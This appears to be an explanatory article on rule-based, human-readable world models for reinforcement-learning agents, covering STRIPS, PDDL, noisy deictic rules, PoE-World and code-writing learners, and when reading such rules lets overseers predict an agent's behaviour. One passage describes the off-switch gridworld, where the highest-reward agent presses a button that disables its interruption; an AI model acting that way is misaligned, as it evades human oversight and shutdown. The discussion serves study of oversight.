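# Human-readable rules as an agent's world model: how they are learned, used and checked

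## World models, rules and what it means to inspect one

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a program or robot that repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts on them. Many agents contain a world model, which predicts what follows from a given situation and action. A chess program has one, since it can work out the position that each legal move would produce. A thermostat switches the heating on when the temperature drops, but it has no world model because no part of it predicts how warm the room will get.

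A world model can consist of explicit if-then rules or short programs, which a person can read. It can also be a neural network, whose predictions come from a very large number of numerical weights and can't be read directly from them. Rules are appealing for oversight because, if an agent plans with them, someone could look up what it predicts about a dangerous action before it takes one. This can fail in several separate ways, and we need terms to tell them apart.

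### States, actions and predictions

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards which actions to take. The state, s, describes the surroundings at one moment, including everything relevant to what happens next. The action, a, is what the agent does in that state. The transition function, p(s′|s,a), gives the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. In a deterministic world, one next state has probability 1 and the rest have probability 0. The reward is a number the agent receives after each step, and the policy is the agent's mapping from situations to actions. Together, the states, actions, rewards and transition function are called a Markov decision process (Saulières, 2025, *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*). The agent's goal is to find the policy with the highest expected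 total reward.

An agent's world model is its own version of the environment's true transition function, and it may be wrong. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys world models that make predictions as text. It stresses that the model's role is counterfactual, meaning that it predicts how things would change if the agent took a certain action. It contrasts this with the many language-model agents that remain reactive. A reactive web agent picks a link without any model of how pages change from click to click.

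Planning means using a world model to choose actions. In a simple version, the agent uses the model to predict the state that would follow from its current state and a candidate action, then the state that would follow from that one and a further action, and so on. This sequence of simulated states is called a rollout. The agent compares the total reward of many rollouts and takes the first action of the best one.

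Real agents rarely see the full state. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) uses the usual transition function for language-model agents but adds an observation, o = O(s), because an agent might see a page of search results but not the database behind it.

Researchers also differ on whether the reward belongs in the world model. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?*, define a "readable world model" as an interpretable representation of an environment's mechanisms. In their experiments, this is the environment's source code, which includes both transitions and rewards. Khan, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *One Life to Learn*, leave the reward out so the same model can serve any goal. Their narrower usage suits questions of oversight better because it separates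 what the agent predicts from what earns it reward.

### Transition functions as rules

Rules describe a transition function more compactly than a table with a row for every pair of state and action. Such a table is impractical for all but tiny worlds and would be tedious to read. Each rule has a precondition, which determines when it applies, and an effect, which determines what then changes. Planning researchers have described actions this way since the early 1970s, in languages that range from logical notation to Python.

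Khan and colleagues' system, OneLife, builds a world model out of laws, each of which is a small program with a precondition and an effect. The precondition, c(s,a), returns true or false. The effect, e(s,a), returns probabilities for what comes next, but only for the attributes that the law governs. The test environment is Crafter-OO, a survival game in which zombies chase the player. One law predicts the player's position when the player makes a move, and another predicts the zombie's position. Neither predicts the player's inventory. Several laws, or none, can apply to the same step.

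Some systems require a rule to include more than a condition and an effect. The instructions in *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) also require a confidence level, a scope and a record of the observations behind each rule. A repeated correlation counts as tentative until a contrasting case or an invariant supports a causal reading. These details help a reader judge how far to trust a rule. For example, "The button opens the door" deserves much less trust if it rests on a single episode in which the door happened to open.

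### Two rooms, a button and some lava

Small grid worlds are a common test bed for such questions. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduced a suite of them in which the agent moves left, right, up or down, stays put when a wall blocks it, loses 1 point per step and gains 50 at the goal. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) revisits the suite with language-model agents, which have to steer around a block of lava. The world below uses the same conventions. A is the agent's starting cell, B the button, D the door, L the lava, G the goal and # a wall.

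```
###########
#A..#..L..#
#...D....G#
#..B#.....#
###########
```

The door starts shut, so the agent has to step on the button, go through the door and get past the lava. Four rules describe everything that can happen:

1. If the agent moves and the next cell in that direction is free, it reaches that cell. Walls and a shut door are not free.
2. If the agent moves while it stands beside lava, it slips into the lava with probability 0.05.
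3. If the agent steps on the button, the door opens.
4. If the agent enters lava, the lava destroys it.

By convention, anything that no rule changes stays as it was. An agent that walks into a wall therefore stays in its cell, and the door remains open after the agent leaves the button.

In the Python version, the state `s` records where the agent is, whether the door is open and whether the agent is intact. The names in capitals hold coordinates from the map, `next_cell` finds the cell in a given direction and `neighbours` lists the four adjacent cells.

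```python
def is_free(cell, s):
    return cell not in WALLS and (cell != DOOR or s["door_open"])

def move(s, a):                               # rule 1
    target = next_cell(s["agent"], a)
    return {**s, "agent": target} if is_free(target, s) else s

def slip(s, a):                               # rule 2
    beside = [c for c in neighbours(s["agent"]) if c in LAVA]
    if beside:
        return [(0.95, move(s, a)), (0.05, {**s, "agent": beside[0]})]
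    return [(1.0, move(s, a))]

def press(s):                                 # rule 3
    return {**s, "door_open": True} if s["agent"] == BUTTON else s

def burn(s):                                  # rule 4
    return {**s, "intact": False} if s["agent"] in LAVA else s

def transition(s, a):
    if not s["intact"]:
        return [(1.0, s)]
    return [(p, burn(press(t))) for p, t in slip(s, a)]
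```

The last function implements p(s′|s,a) by returning each possible next state with its probability. If the agent is in the cell just below the lava and moves right, the function returns two possible next states. With probability 0.95 the agent is one cell to the right, and with probability 0.05 it is in the lava and destroyed. A table would be much longer, because it would need a row for each action in each state. The agent can occupy 25 cells, the door is open or shut, and the agent is intact or destroyed, so there are 100 states. With four actions in each, the table would have 400 rows, some of them for states that can never arise.

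The rules also interact. Rule 1 alone gives the wrong prediction below the lava, since rule 2 overrides it one time in 20. This problem can be considerably worse with learned rules. *Neuro-Symbolic Synergy for World Modeling* (2026) prints a learned rule from a crafting environment, a Python function that scores a proposed next state. It returns −1 for a clear violation, 0 when the action is not a move, and values closer to zero under uncertainty. It also mildly favours a change in the output slot, but it covers only part of how crafting works. Other rules penalise changes to unrelated products, and the final score is a weighted combination of the rules' scores. Someone who read only that one rule would get a wrong idea of what the whole model predicts.

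Two routes lead from the door to the goal. The direct route passes just under the lava, for a total trip of 11 moves. The detour along the bottom row brings the total to 13 moves but never comes beside the lava. With 50 points for the goal and a loss of 1 per step, the detour earns 37. The direct route earns 39 with probability 0.95 and −10 with probability 0.05, an average of 36.55. A planner with these rules should therefore take the detour, which earns slightly more on average even though the reward includes no separate penalty for destruction.

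### World model, policy and explanation after the fact

None of the four rules determines where the agent should go. If the agent lost 2 points per step, the direct route would score higher, by 25.6 to 24, even though the rules would be the same. A rule such as "if the door is shut, walk to the button" belongs to a policy rather than a world model. It would stop being good advice if someone moved the goal into the left room, but the rule that the button opens the door would still be true.

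The off-switch environment of Leike and colleagues shows why this matters for safety. To reach the goal, the agent has to enter a cell that, half of the time, interrupts it and holds it there until the episode ends. One true rule of this world is that stepping on a button off the direct path disables the interruption. The designers want an agent that leaves the button alone, but the agent with the highest reward presses it. Both agents could have the same world model, so an overseer who read only that model could not tell them apart.

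Zhang, Cui and their co-authors note that a known world model can support planning but does not directly specify how to act. In their set-up, a coding agent, OpenAI's Codex, reads the environment's source code and writes a separate program that serves as the policy. *Beyond Next-Observation Prediction* (2026) tries to keep the world model separate from the policy by prompting an agent to describe cause and effect in its environment and forbidding it to suggest actions or plans. But the prompt also requests the dynamics most relevant to the current goal, so the goal still shapes which rules the agent writes down.

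Rules can also be extracted after the fact, by fitting a readable surrogate to the behaviour of a neural network that already makes the decisions. Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues (2026) do this in *ORCAID* for networks that control continuous quantities, such as the acceleration of a car that has to rock its way out of a valley. They run the trained network, sample more states near the ones it visited and record the network's action in each. A decision tree then divides the states into regions, using tests on weighted sums of features, and each region gets a linear formula for the action. They merge neighbouring regions to get a short list of rules from conditions to actions. They judge the surrogate by its fidelity (how closely its actions match the network's), how well it performs the task and how few parameters it needs.

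Such a list looks just like a rule-based policy, but the network still makes the decisions unless someone replaces it with the list, and the two can disagree. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) reports results for surrogates of networks that play Atari games. In Road Runner, a decision tree slightly outscored the network it imitated, although its fidelity was only 54.7%. In Ms. Pac-Man, a logistic regression reached 82.9% fidelity but played poorly. A surrogate that plays well is therefore weak evidence about what goes on in the network.

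Researchers have studied readable policies more than readable world models. Saulières counts 88 works on interpretable policies, 34 of them surrogates, and 49 that make some part of the decision process (states, rewards or transitions) readable. All 16 surrogate methods among those 49 simplify the description of the states, and none extracts a transition function. The survey's selection ends in 2024, and Li and colleagues see rapid growth in text-based world models from 2025 onward, so the balance has probably shifted.

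### When reading the rules would be informative

Suppose an overseer reads the four rules of the two-room world and finds them reasonable. For that to be informative about the agent, four conditions have to hold:

1. The rules are accurate: they predict what actually happens in the environment, including in situations that the agent has not met yet.
2. The symbols mean what they say: `door_open` is true when the door is open and false when it is shut, and likewise for every other name in the rules.
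3. The agent acts on the rules: its choices follow from the world model on display and not from some other process. This is behavioural faithfulness.
4. A person can follow them: the overseer can work out, in the time available, what the rules imply for the situation at hand.

Any of these can fail while the others hold. Suppose the true probability of slipping is 0.2 in the version where each step loses 2 points and the planner therefore goes under the lava. The rules are clear and the agent does plan with them, but it runs four times the risk that it and the overseer expect. Failures of meaning can do as much harm. In one episode from *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, the agent moves along beneath a row of lava, miscounts its column, concludes that it is under the clear gap, and steps up into the lava. An agent could make this mistake even with a perfect copy of rule 4. Behavioural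 faithfulness would fail if the agent displayed the four rules while a neural network picked the moves. Finally, four thousand weighted rules may not be as easy to follow as these four.

Two of the conditions resemble ideas in the older literature on explanation. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which shares its main title with Saulières's survey, defines fidelity as how faithful an explanation is to the model's true prediction. This is close to behavioural faithfulness but weaker, since a surrogate can closely match a network's actions without helping to produce them. The 2022 survey also lists cognitive load, the mental resources a task demands of a person, but says it is hard to measure.

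The conditions also call for different tests. Recorded transitions are enough to check accuracy in the situations they cover, but to check the symbols, someone has to compare them with the scene itself. To test behavioural faithfulness, an experimenter can change a rule and see whether the agent's choices change with it. For the last condition, there is little substitute for giving people the rules and asking them what will happen next.

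## The forms a rule-based world model takes

Python is only one way to write the rules of the two-room world. Older planning notations are stricter and can express less. Plain English can express almost anything, but a computer needs a language model to use it. The notation affects whether a computer can run the rules directly, whether someone can edit one rule without disturbing the others, and whether a program can prove that something holds in every case the rules cover.

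### Deterministic operators

Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, designed a planner for a robot that moves around and rearranges objects. It describes each action by an operator, which has a name, a precondition and two lists of effects. The add list contains the facts that become true, and the delete list contains the facts that may no longer be true. In this format, stepping onto the button looks like this:

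```
step-onto-button(x)
    precondition   at(agent, x), adjacent(x, button)
    delete list    at(agent, x)
    add list       at(agent, button), open(door)
```

The two-room world has no separate action for pressing the button, so this operator has to combine rule 1 (the agent moves) with rule 3 (the door opens). A second operator covers moves to other free cells. Nilsson and Fikes use "world model" for the set of facts that describes a single state, but here it means the set of operators.

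Any fact that doesn't appear in an operator stays as it was, as in the two-room rules. Planning researchers call this the frame assumption. It is one answer to the frame problem, the difficulty of stating everything an action leaves unchanged.

The assumption can fail when one fact depends on another. Suppose the state also contains the fact that the agent is beside lava. Once the agent walks away, that fact is false, but a delete list that mentions only the agent's position won't remove it. Nilsson and Fikes therefore separate primitive facts from derived ones. Delete lists handle the primitive facts, and each derived fact is stored with a record of the primitive facts it depends on, so the planner can tell when it is no longer true.

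Most later planners use some version of PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. Ghallab, Howe and colleagues (1998) defined it in *PDDL* for a competition, so that different planners could attempt the same problems. They wanted it to express the "physics" of a domain and leave out "advice" about which actions serve which goals. This is the same distinction as that between a world model and a policy.

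PDDL has no delete list. An effect simply asserts that something is not the case. It also allows conditional effects, marked by `when`, so a single action can cover rules 1 and 3:

```
(:action move
  :parameters (?from ?to - cell)
  :precondition (and (at-agent ?from) (adjacent ?from ?to) (free ?to))
  :effect (and (not (at-agent ?from)) (at-agent ?to)
               (when (= ?to button) (free door))))
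```

`button` and `door` are names of cells, and the last line is rule 3. If the condition after `when` is false, the agent still moves but the door stays as it was. If the precondition is false, the action isn't available. So unlike the Python version, this one doesn't let the agent walk into a wall and stay put. This doesn't hurt planning, but the model gives no prediction for a recorded step in which the agent bumped into a wall.

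Operators are the easiest form to check. A computer can run them directly, and in a world with only 100 states it can follow every possible sequence of moves and verify that the agent never reaches the goal without first stepping on the button. Even trivial checks are useful, because a parser immediately finds mistakes that people easily overlook. For example, the PDDL manual requires every use of a predicate to match its declaration, but its own introductory example declares `in` with two arguments and then uses it with one.

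Editing is also fairly safe. Each PDDL action has one definition, so changing it affects only the predictions for that action. For example, someone deleting the `when` line above would know beforehand that the model would never predict that the door opens.

These operators leave out rule 2 because they have no probabilities and so can't express a 5% chance of slipping into the lava. A planner that used them would take the direct route and predict a total of 39 points, when the true average is 36.55.

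The 1998 version of PDDL included a feature for safety constraints. The 2000 competition left it out, along with several other features that nobody had used in the first competition, according to *PDDL papers*, a list of PDDL versions from ICAPS, the main automated-planning conference.

### Noisy deictic rules

Pasula, Zettlemoyer and Kaelbling (2007), in *Learning Symbolic Models of Stochastic Domains*, needed probabilities because they worked with a simulated robot gripper in a world of blocks where piles fall over and the gripper often fails. Their rules give each action a list of possible outcomes with probabilities that add up to 1. Each outcome is a set of changes that happen together. Lang and Toussaint (2010), in *Planning with Noisy Probabilistic Relational Rules*, give this example for a robot that tries to grab a ball:

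```
grab(X):  on(X, Y), ball(X), cube(Y), table(Z)
    0.7   inhand(X), not on(X, Y)
    0.2   on(X, Z), not on(X, Y)
    0.1   noise
```

The robot ends up holding the ball with probability 0.7 and drops it on the table with probability 0.2. The action's only argument is the ball, X. The other two objects, Y (the cube below X) and Z (the table), are deictic references, which means that the rule identifies them by their relation to the action or the agent. This gives the planner far fewer actions to consider. With 20 objects, `grab(X)` has 20 possible instances, while `grab(X, Y)` would have 400.

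The remaining 0.1 probability goes to the noise outcome, which covers everything too rare or complicated to list, such as the arm pushing all the other objects off the table.

In this language, the rule for moving beside lava becomes:

```
move(D):  at(agent, X), ahead(X, D, Y), free(Y), not lava(Y),
          beside(X, Z), lava(Z)
    0.95  at(agent, Y), not at(agent, X)
    0.05  at(agent, Z), not at(agent, X), not intact(agent)
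```

D is the direction of the move, Y is the cell ahead and Z is the lava cell beside the agent. Moves into a wall or straight into the lava need separate rules.

A deictic reference has to pick out exactly one object, or the rule doesn't apply. This works when the map has one block of lava. If it had a second block on the other side of the path, "the lava beside the agent" would pick out two cells, and the rule would stop applying where the danger had increased. The Python version would still apply, using the first lava cell in its list. Neither behaviour is obvious from the English version of rule 2.

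The noise outcome is a safety concern because it can hide rare events, which are often the ones that matter. Suppose the second outcome above were `0.05 noise`. The rule would be shorter and still true, but neither a reader nor the planner could use it to foresee that the agent might be destroyed. According to Lang and Toussaint, Pasula and colleagues handle noise during planning by assuming that the state doesn't change and discounting the value of what follows. In the two-room world, this would send the agent under the lava unless the discount removed roughly four fifths of the remaining value.

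Noise also limits what a program can compute or prove. It can't sample a noise outcome without a further assumption about what that outcome contains. As Pasula and colleagues acknowledge, their rules no longer define a true probability distribution. They use a small constant, p_min, as a lower bound on the probability of any particular state given that noise occurs. Since p_min times the number of states can't exceed 1, it is at most 0.01 in a world with 100 states, and a noise outcome with probability 0.05 then guarantees any given state a probability of only 0.0005. A program can prove that the probability of a disaster is at most the combined probability of noise and the listed outcomes that lead to the disaster, but it can't prove that the disaster is impossible.

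Pasula and colleagues require that at most one specific rule applies to any state and action, which complicates editing. In English, a rule about lava can override the rule for ordinary moves, but in their language the ordinary rule needs an extra condition that the agent isn't beside lava. If an overseer adds a lava rule and forgets this condition, both rules apply beside lava. Lang and Toussaint then fall back on a default rule that attributes every change to noise, which gives almost no information about what will happen. Their tree-search planners also ignore any action that doesn't have exactly one applicable rule. An edit meant to warn the agent about lava could therefore stop it from considering any move away from the lava.

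### Laws written as programs

The laws of Khan and colleagues are Python code, so they can use arithmetic and loops. One law their system produced computes how far a zombie is from the player on each axis, then moves the zombie one step closer, horizontally first. Khan and colleagues chose Python over PDDL partly for reasons that have little to do with the needs of human readers. Standard PDDL doesn't easily capture random events. They also found that language models, which write the laws, are much better at Python than at probabilistic PDDL, and that PDDL descriptions of their game's state became prohibitively large.

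Rule 3 of the two-room world would be a law of its own:

```python
class ButtonOpensDoor:
    def precondition(self, s, a):
        return next_cell(s["agent"], a) == BUTTON

    def effect(self, s, a):
        return {"door_open": {True: 1.0}}
```

Another law can deal with where the agent ends up. When several laws predict the same attribute, Khan and colleagues combine them with this formula:

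p(o = v | s, a) ∝ ∏ᵢ φᵢ(v | s, a)^θᵢ

Here o is an attribute, such as a zombie's horizontal position, and v is one of its possible values. Law i gives that value probability φᵢ and has weight θᵢ, which comes from fitting the model to recorded steps. The product runs over the laws that predict this attribute and whose preconditions hold. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the last step is to rescale the results to add up to 1.

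For example, two laws about a zombie's next step might have weights of 1 for law A and 0.5 for law B. The weight of 0.5 means taking the square root of law B's probabilities.

| Step | Law A | Law B | Square root of B | A × root of B | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.632 | 0.443 | 0.72 |
| Stay | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.632 | 0.126 | 0.21 |
| Right | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.447 | 0.045 | 0.07 |

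The model's probabilities for left and right both fall outside the range given by the two laws. Left gets 0.72, although neither law puts it above 0.7, and right gets 0.07, although neither puts it below 0.1. This is because law A makes left seven times as likely as right, and law B raises that ratio to nearly ten. To find out what the model predicts, a reader has to identify every law that applies, look up the weights and do the arithmetic.

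*PoE-World* (Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of product for Atari games. Its language model writes plain deterministic programs, which might set a player's vertical velocity to −4. Separate software turns each value into a distribution that peaks at that value and leaves a little probability elsewhere. If the other values had zero probability, a single law could rule out an outcome entirely, since zero raised to any positive power is still zero. Attributes that the program doesn't set get the same probability for every value. An exactly uniform prediction multiplies every outcome by the same number and so cancels out, although Khan and colleagues regard such predictions as a source of noise in PoE-World.

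This cancellation can mislead a reader of Khan and colleagues' laws. Two of the laws apply to skeletons at all times. Under the idle law, a skeleton stays where it is, and under the movement law, its position on each axis may stay the same or shift by one in either direction. Suppose the movement law spreads its probability evenly over the three positions on an axis, and the idle law gives 0.98 to staying and 0.01 to each neighbour. The movement law then only limits each shift to one position, and how often the skeleton moves depends entirely on the idle law's weight. On each axis, the skeleton keeps its position 98% of the time at weight 1 and only about 61% of the time at weight 0.25.

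The model also treats attributes as independent given the current state and action, so it can misjudge changes that occur together. Suppose one law gives the agent a 0.05 chance of landing in the lava and another gives it a 0.05 chance of being destroyed. The combined model assigns a probability of only 0.0025 to both happening. It assigns 0.0475 each to the agent being intact in the lava and to it being destroyed on dry floor. A noisy deictic rule avoids this by putting both changes in one outcome. A model made of laws can instead delay destruction by a step, using a law that applies only when the agent is already in the lava.

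PoE-World adds hard constraints to exclude impossible scenes. A scene needs to satisfy at least one of them, not all, because the physics of these games is odd. For example, a player who climbs down a ladder can overlap the platform. Once there is one constraint, each new one can therefore only make the model more permissive.

Laws can be run as written, to score a proposed next state or sample one. They are also partly modular, since a faulty zombie law doesn't directly affect the predicted inventory. But writing 0.6 into law A isn't enough to make the model give left a probability of 0.6, because law B also affects the prediction and the weights were fitted to the old version of A.

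Python programs are harder to check formally than operators. A program can run the Python version of the two-room world on all 400 pairs of state and action. The state in Khan and colleagues' game has over 100 entries, so even if each had only two possible values, there would be more than 10³⁰ states, too many to check one by one. No general method can prove arbitrary properties of arbitrary Python programs, so in practice people would mostly have to test a sample of states, which could miss the ones that matter.

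The whole transition function can also be written as a single program, as in the two-room example. Piriyakulkij and colleagues compare their system, PoE-World, with one of this type, WorldCoder, on the game Montezuma's Revenge. WorldCoder's program had fewer than 100 lines and PoE-World's had more than 4,000, but WorldCoder's left out important constraints on movement and let the player fly around the map. A single program has no weights, so a reader can trace a prediction through it line by line. But a change to one line can affect everything that runs after it, and there is no way to reduce the influence of one bad part.

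### Rules in ordinary language

Rule 2 first appeared as an English sentence: an agent that moves while it stands beside lava slips into it with probability 0.05. This wording doesn't specify whether "beside" includes diagonal neighbours. In the Python version it doesn't. If it did, the direct route would involve three risky moves instead of one. In the variant where each step deducts 2 points, the direct route's average would then drop from 25.6 to about 21.2, and the detour, at 24 points, would become the better route. The sentence also leaves open whether pushing against a wall counts as a move, which it does in the Python version.

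PoE-World shows how much detail code has to add to an English rule. A language model first writes causal explanations in English, for example that a player touching a ladder gets a vertical velocity of −4, and then turns each one into a program. The programs also specify the side of contact and a threshold for how much contact counts as touching. In three printed examples, the threshold is 0.6 for a conveyor belt, 1.0 for a jump from a platform and 0.3 for a rightward jump from a platform. In English, all three would probably be "touch". The program for the rightward jump also specifies a sequence of seven vertical velocities, from −6 to 9, where an English sentence would just be "the player jumps".

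Many agents built on language models keep their rules as text. The descriptions of cause and effect in *Beyond Next-Observation Prediction* are an example. These rules can't run by themselves, so a language model has to read them along with a description of the situation and make the prediction. The transition function is therefore the text and the language model together, and only the text is readable. A different language model, or the same one given a differently worded description, may make a different prediction from the same rules.

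Rules written as text are the easiest to edit, since anyone can change a sentence, but the effects of an edit are also the hardest to foresee. If an overseer deletes the rule about slipping, the network may still predict slips because of what it learned about lava in training. The rules can't be formally checked until someone translates them into a formal language, and a proof would then apply to the translation.

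English can express things for which the formal vocabulary has no predicate yet, such as a suspicion that the floor near the lava looks brittle, and it can convey how tentative a rule is. These advantages may be why the programs also contain English comments. But a comment has no effect on what the program does. In Khan and colleagues' idle law for skeletons, the comment describes the law as applying only to skeletons that "aren't otherwise engaged", but the line of code below it applies the law in every state.

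## How the rules are learned from experience

A rule learner starts with recorded transitions, each consisting of a state, the action the agent took and the state that followed. It has to turn these into rules that also predict unrecorded transitions. In the 2000s, researchers did this by searching through rule sets in a fixed logical language. Many newer systems have a language model write the rules as code, then use the recorded transitions to test, repair or weight them.

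### Searching over rule sets

Pasula and colleagues look for the rule set R with the highest score:

S(R) = Σ log P̂(s′|s,a) − α Σ PEN(r)

The first sum runs over the recorded transitions. P̂ is the probability that the rules assign to what happened, or a lower bound on it if the rule that applies has a noise outcome. The second sum runs over the rules, and PEN(r) is the number of conditions and effects in rule r. The constant α, set to 0.5, is the penalty for each condition or effect. The worked example uses base-10 logarithms, so adding a condition raises the score only if it makes the recordings more than √10, or about 3.2, times as probable. Without the penalty, a learner could write a separate rule for each recorded transition, which would fit the recordings well but predict almost nothing new.

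Finding the best rule set is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in every case. Pasula and colleagues use greedy search, which repeatedly makes the single change to the rule set that raises its score most, and stops when no change helps. The search starts with only a default rule, which attributes every change in the world to noise. Eleven operators then propose changes to the rule set.

The most elaborate operator takes a transition that the default rule still covers and builds a rule from every fact about the objects involved. In one example, a gripper lifts one block off another, and the rule starts with 18 conditions, including that the block isn't on top of itself. The operator then removes conditions as long as the score improves, which leaves four: the hand is empty, the block has nothing on it, its height is 2 and it rests on another block. Simpler operators delete a rule,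 add or remove a single condition or deictic reference, split a rule to cover different cases, or loosen "height is 2" to "height is at least 2". A new rule replaces every old rule that covers any of the same transitions.

Each candidate rule also needs outcomes and their probabilities. The learner starts with one outcome for each distinct set of changes in the recordings, then merges or drops outcomes if that improves the score. When no two outcomes can explain the same transition, the best probability for an outcome is the share of transitions it explains. A noise outcome can explain any transition, including those explained by other outcomes, so rules that include one need a numerical method to estimate the probabilities.

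Pasula and colleagues illustrate the search with three transitions in which a gripper tries to put a block on a target block. In the first two, the target already has a block on top, and the held block lands on that block in one case and on the table in the other. In the third, the target is clear and the held block lands on it. They set p_min to 10⁻⁷, so a transition that only noise explains lowers the score by at least 7 points.

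| Change to the rule set | Score |
|---|---|
| None: the default rule treats all three transitions as noise | −21 |
| Add one rule for putting a block on any target | −10.443 |
| Make this rule refer to the block on top of the target | −10.102 |
| Add a rule for clear targets | −4.602 |

The change in the third row barely improves the score, because the more specific rule no longer covers the clear target. But it makes the last change possible, which gains more than 5 points. Greedy search would have rejected the third row's change if it had lowered the score even slightly. The search isn't guaranteed to find the best rule set, as Pasula and colleagues acknowledge.

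The score also affects whether a rule lists a rare event as a separate outcome or leaves it in the noise outcome. Suppose a learned rule already covers moves beside lava, and the recordings contain one slip. Listing the slip as an outcome adds three effects, which carry a penalty of 1.5 points, but raises the score for that transition by 7. With these settings, one recorded slip is enough for a reader to see the danger in the rule.

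Pasula and colleagues tested the method on a physics simulation of blocks that can topple. The reward was the average height of the blocks, so the agent had to build stacks. Doing nothing earned 9.2, and a person directing the gripper earned 16.2. An agent that planned with the learned rules came close to the person's result.

Removing one part of the method at a time showed that every part was needed. Without noise outcomes, the rules had to account for every way a pile could fall, so they overfitted, and the agent did about as well as if it had done nothing. The result was similar when the vocabulary had no terms for a block's height or for one block being somewhere above another, which the full method could define from simpler terms. Without deictic references, the learner produced a few very noisy rules and the planner didn't act at all.

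The data in these tests was unusually helpful. Pasula and colleagues generated random situations, biased so that in about half of them the action had a chance of changing something. An agent that gathers its own data would see a tall stack fall only if it had first built one. Pasula and colleagues also expected the search to require too much computation in more complex worlds.

### One program, written and repaired by a language model

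A language model can skip much of this search because it can often propose a plausible program straight away. Li and colleagues describe the language model in such systems as writing the world model rather than serving as one. Checking the program against the recordings then shows where it is wrong.

WorldCoder (Tang, Key and Ellis, 2024) was an early system of this kind. It keeps a set of candidate programs, repeatedly picks one whose predictions contradict the recordings, and has a language model repair it. It picks by Thompson sampling, which usually selects the most promising candidate but sometimes tries an uncertain one (Dainese, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024, *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models*). Tang, Key and Ellis applied WorldCoder to two grid-world tasks.

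Dainese and colleagues developed their own method, GIF-MCTS, at about the same time. The name combines "generate, improve and fix" with Monte Carlo tree search, a technique that spends most of its effort on branches that have scored well and some on branches it has barely explored. Each node of the tree holds a complete program. To add a node, the search asks the language model to do one of the following:

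- **Generate:** keep the opening lines of an existing program and write the rest afresh. Each level of the tree fixes two more lines.
- **Improve:** look at the whole program and one transition it predicts wrongly, explain the mistake and correct it.
- **Fix:** repair a program that crashes, using the error message.

A program that crashes scores 0, so the search would normally abandon it even if fixing one typo would make it correct. GIF-MCTS gives such a program a temporary score while the language model makes up to three attempts to fix it. The search ends when a program reproduces every recorded transition or the budget runs out.

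The score is the program's accuracy on the recordings, with equal weight on the next state, the reward and whether the episode has ended. This can make a bad program look better than it is. Suppose the recording is the 13-move detour through the two-room world, and a program always predicts that the state stays the same, the reward is −1 and the episode continues. It gets every state wrong but correctly predicts 12 of the 13 rewards and 12 of the 13 end signals, so its accuracy is 62%.

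GIF-MCTS needs a deterministic, fully observable environment and a description detailed enough for someone to infer how the environment works. For most of their 18 test environments, Dainese and colleagues recorded only ten episodes, half of them equivalent to random play. Because the description already explains so much, the recordings serve more to test the program than to supply its rules. The environments also come from a public software library, so the language model's training data may have included their source code.

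On these environments, GIF-MCTS did as well as or better than WorldCoder. The finished programs ran 10,000 to a million times as fast as a language model that predicts each step directly.

Researchers now use both systems mainly as baselines. No deterministic program can reproduce recordings in which the same action in the same state has different results. In games with chance or complicated physics, systems that combine many small laws outperformed WorldCoder in 2025. Researchers still build learners that write a single program, but the 2026 learners add ways to handle uncertainty or select the language model's input.

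### PoE-World: propose many laws, then prune

Piriyakulkij and colleagues start PoE-World with a demonstration of fewer than 1,000 frames, or under a minute of play. In Montezuma's Revenge, the demonstration never earns a point. It only shows how things move and interact. An object detector turns each frame into a list of objects, and learning then proceeds in a loop:

1. A language model sees a short stretch of the recording, with the changes to one type of object at a time. It suggests causes for each change and turns them into small programs. Separate prompts deal with matters such as how objects move by themselves, what happens on contact, and how objects appear and disappear.
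2. A numerical optimiser finds the weights that make the recording most probable under the product formula. A penalty keeps the weights from growing too large.
3. The system deletes every program with a weight below 0.01.
4. The agent plays using the model, the new observations join the recording and the loop starts again.

The language model can make many wrong guesses here as long as some are right. For one prompt, it must give four possible reasons for the observed changes, and the fitting step then gives less weight to programs that predict badly. WorldCoder has no such weights, and Piriyakulkij and colleagues suggest that this may be why its model of Montezuma's Revenge included an ability to fire bullets, which the game doesn't have.

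They ran both systems with the same planner and compared them with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that learns a policy by trial and error without a world model. They also built a variant of each game with familiar objects rearranged, and provided no demonstrations of it.

| Game | PoE-World | WorldCoder | PPO, 100,000 steps | PPO, 20 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −12.3 | −17.0 | −21.0 | 17.0 |
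| Pong with three balls and three opponents | −13.7 | −19.0 | −18.7 | 1.3 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Montezuma's Revenge, rearranged | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A Pong game ends when one side reaches 21 points, and the score is the difference between the two sides' points. PoE-World therefore lost by about 21 to 9, while PPO won by 21 to 4 after 20 million steps. But PoE-World needed far fewer steps, at most 3,000 of its own after the demonstration. In Montezuma's Revenge, a score of 100 means the player collected the first key, which takes at least 100 actions.

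The learned model can also speed up PPO. After Piriyakulkij and colleagues trained it inside the model, PPO needed 200,000 steps instead of a million in the real game to beat a random player.

PoE-World's model of Montezuma's Revenge is much longer than WorldCoder's and more accurate. On 1,000 frames of random play, it predicted the whole next observation correctly 31% of the time, compared with 10% for WorldCoder. For individual attributes of moving objects, such as velocity, it was correct 76% of the time, compared with 58% for WorldCoder.

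A model that gets 69% of observations wrong can still help a player through 100 actions, partly because the agent makes a new plan when its current one stops working. Many of the errors are probably also harmless, since a skull's exact position doesn't matter while the player is on a distant ladder.

The experiment with hard constraints, which exclude impossible scenes, also suggests that one-step accuracy is a poor guide to a model's usefulness. The planner reached the key in 5 of 9 tries with the constraints and 2 of 9 without them, although accuracy hardly changed (0.31 against 0.30). In the rearranged game, it succeeded in 4 of 9 tries with them and 2 of 9 without, at the same accuracy of 0.43. With so few tries, a gap at least as large as 5 to 2 in favour of the constraints would occur about one time in six even if they made no difference.

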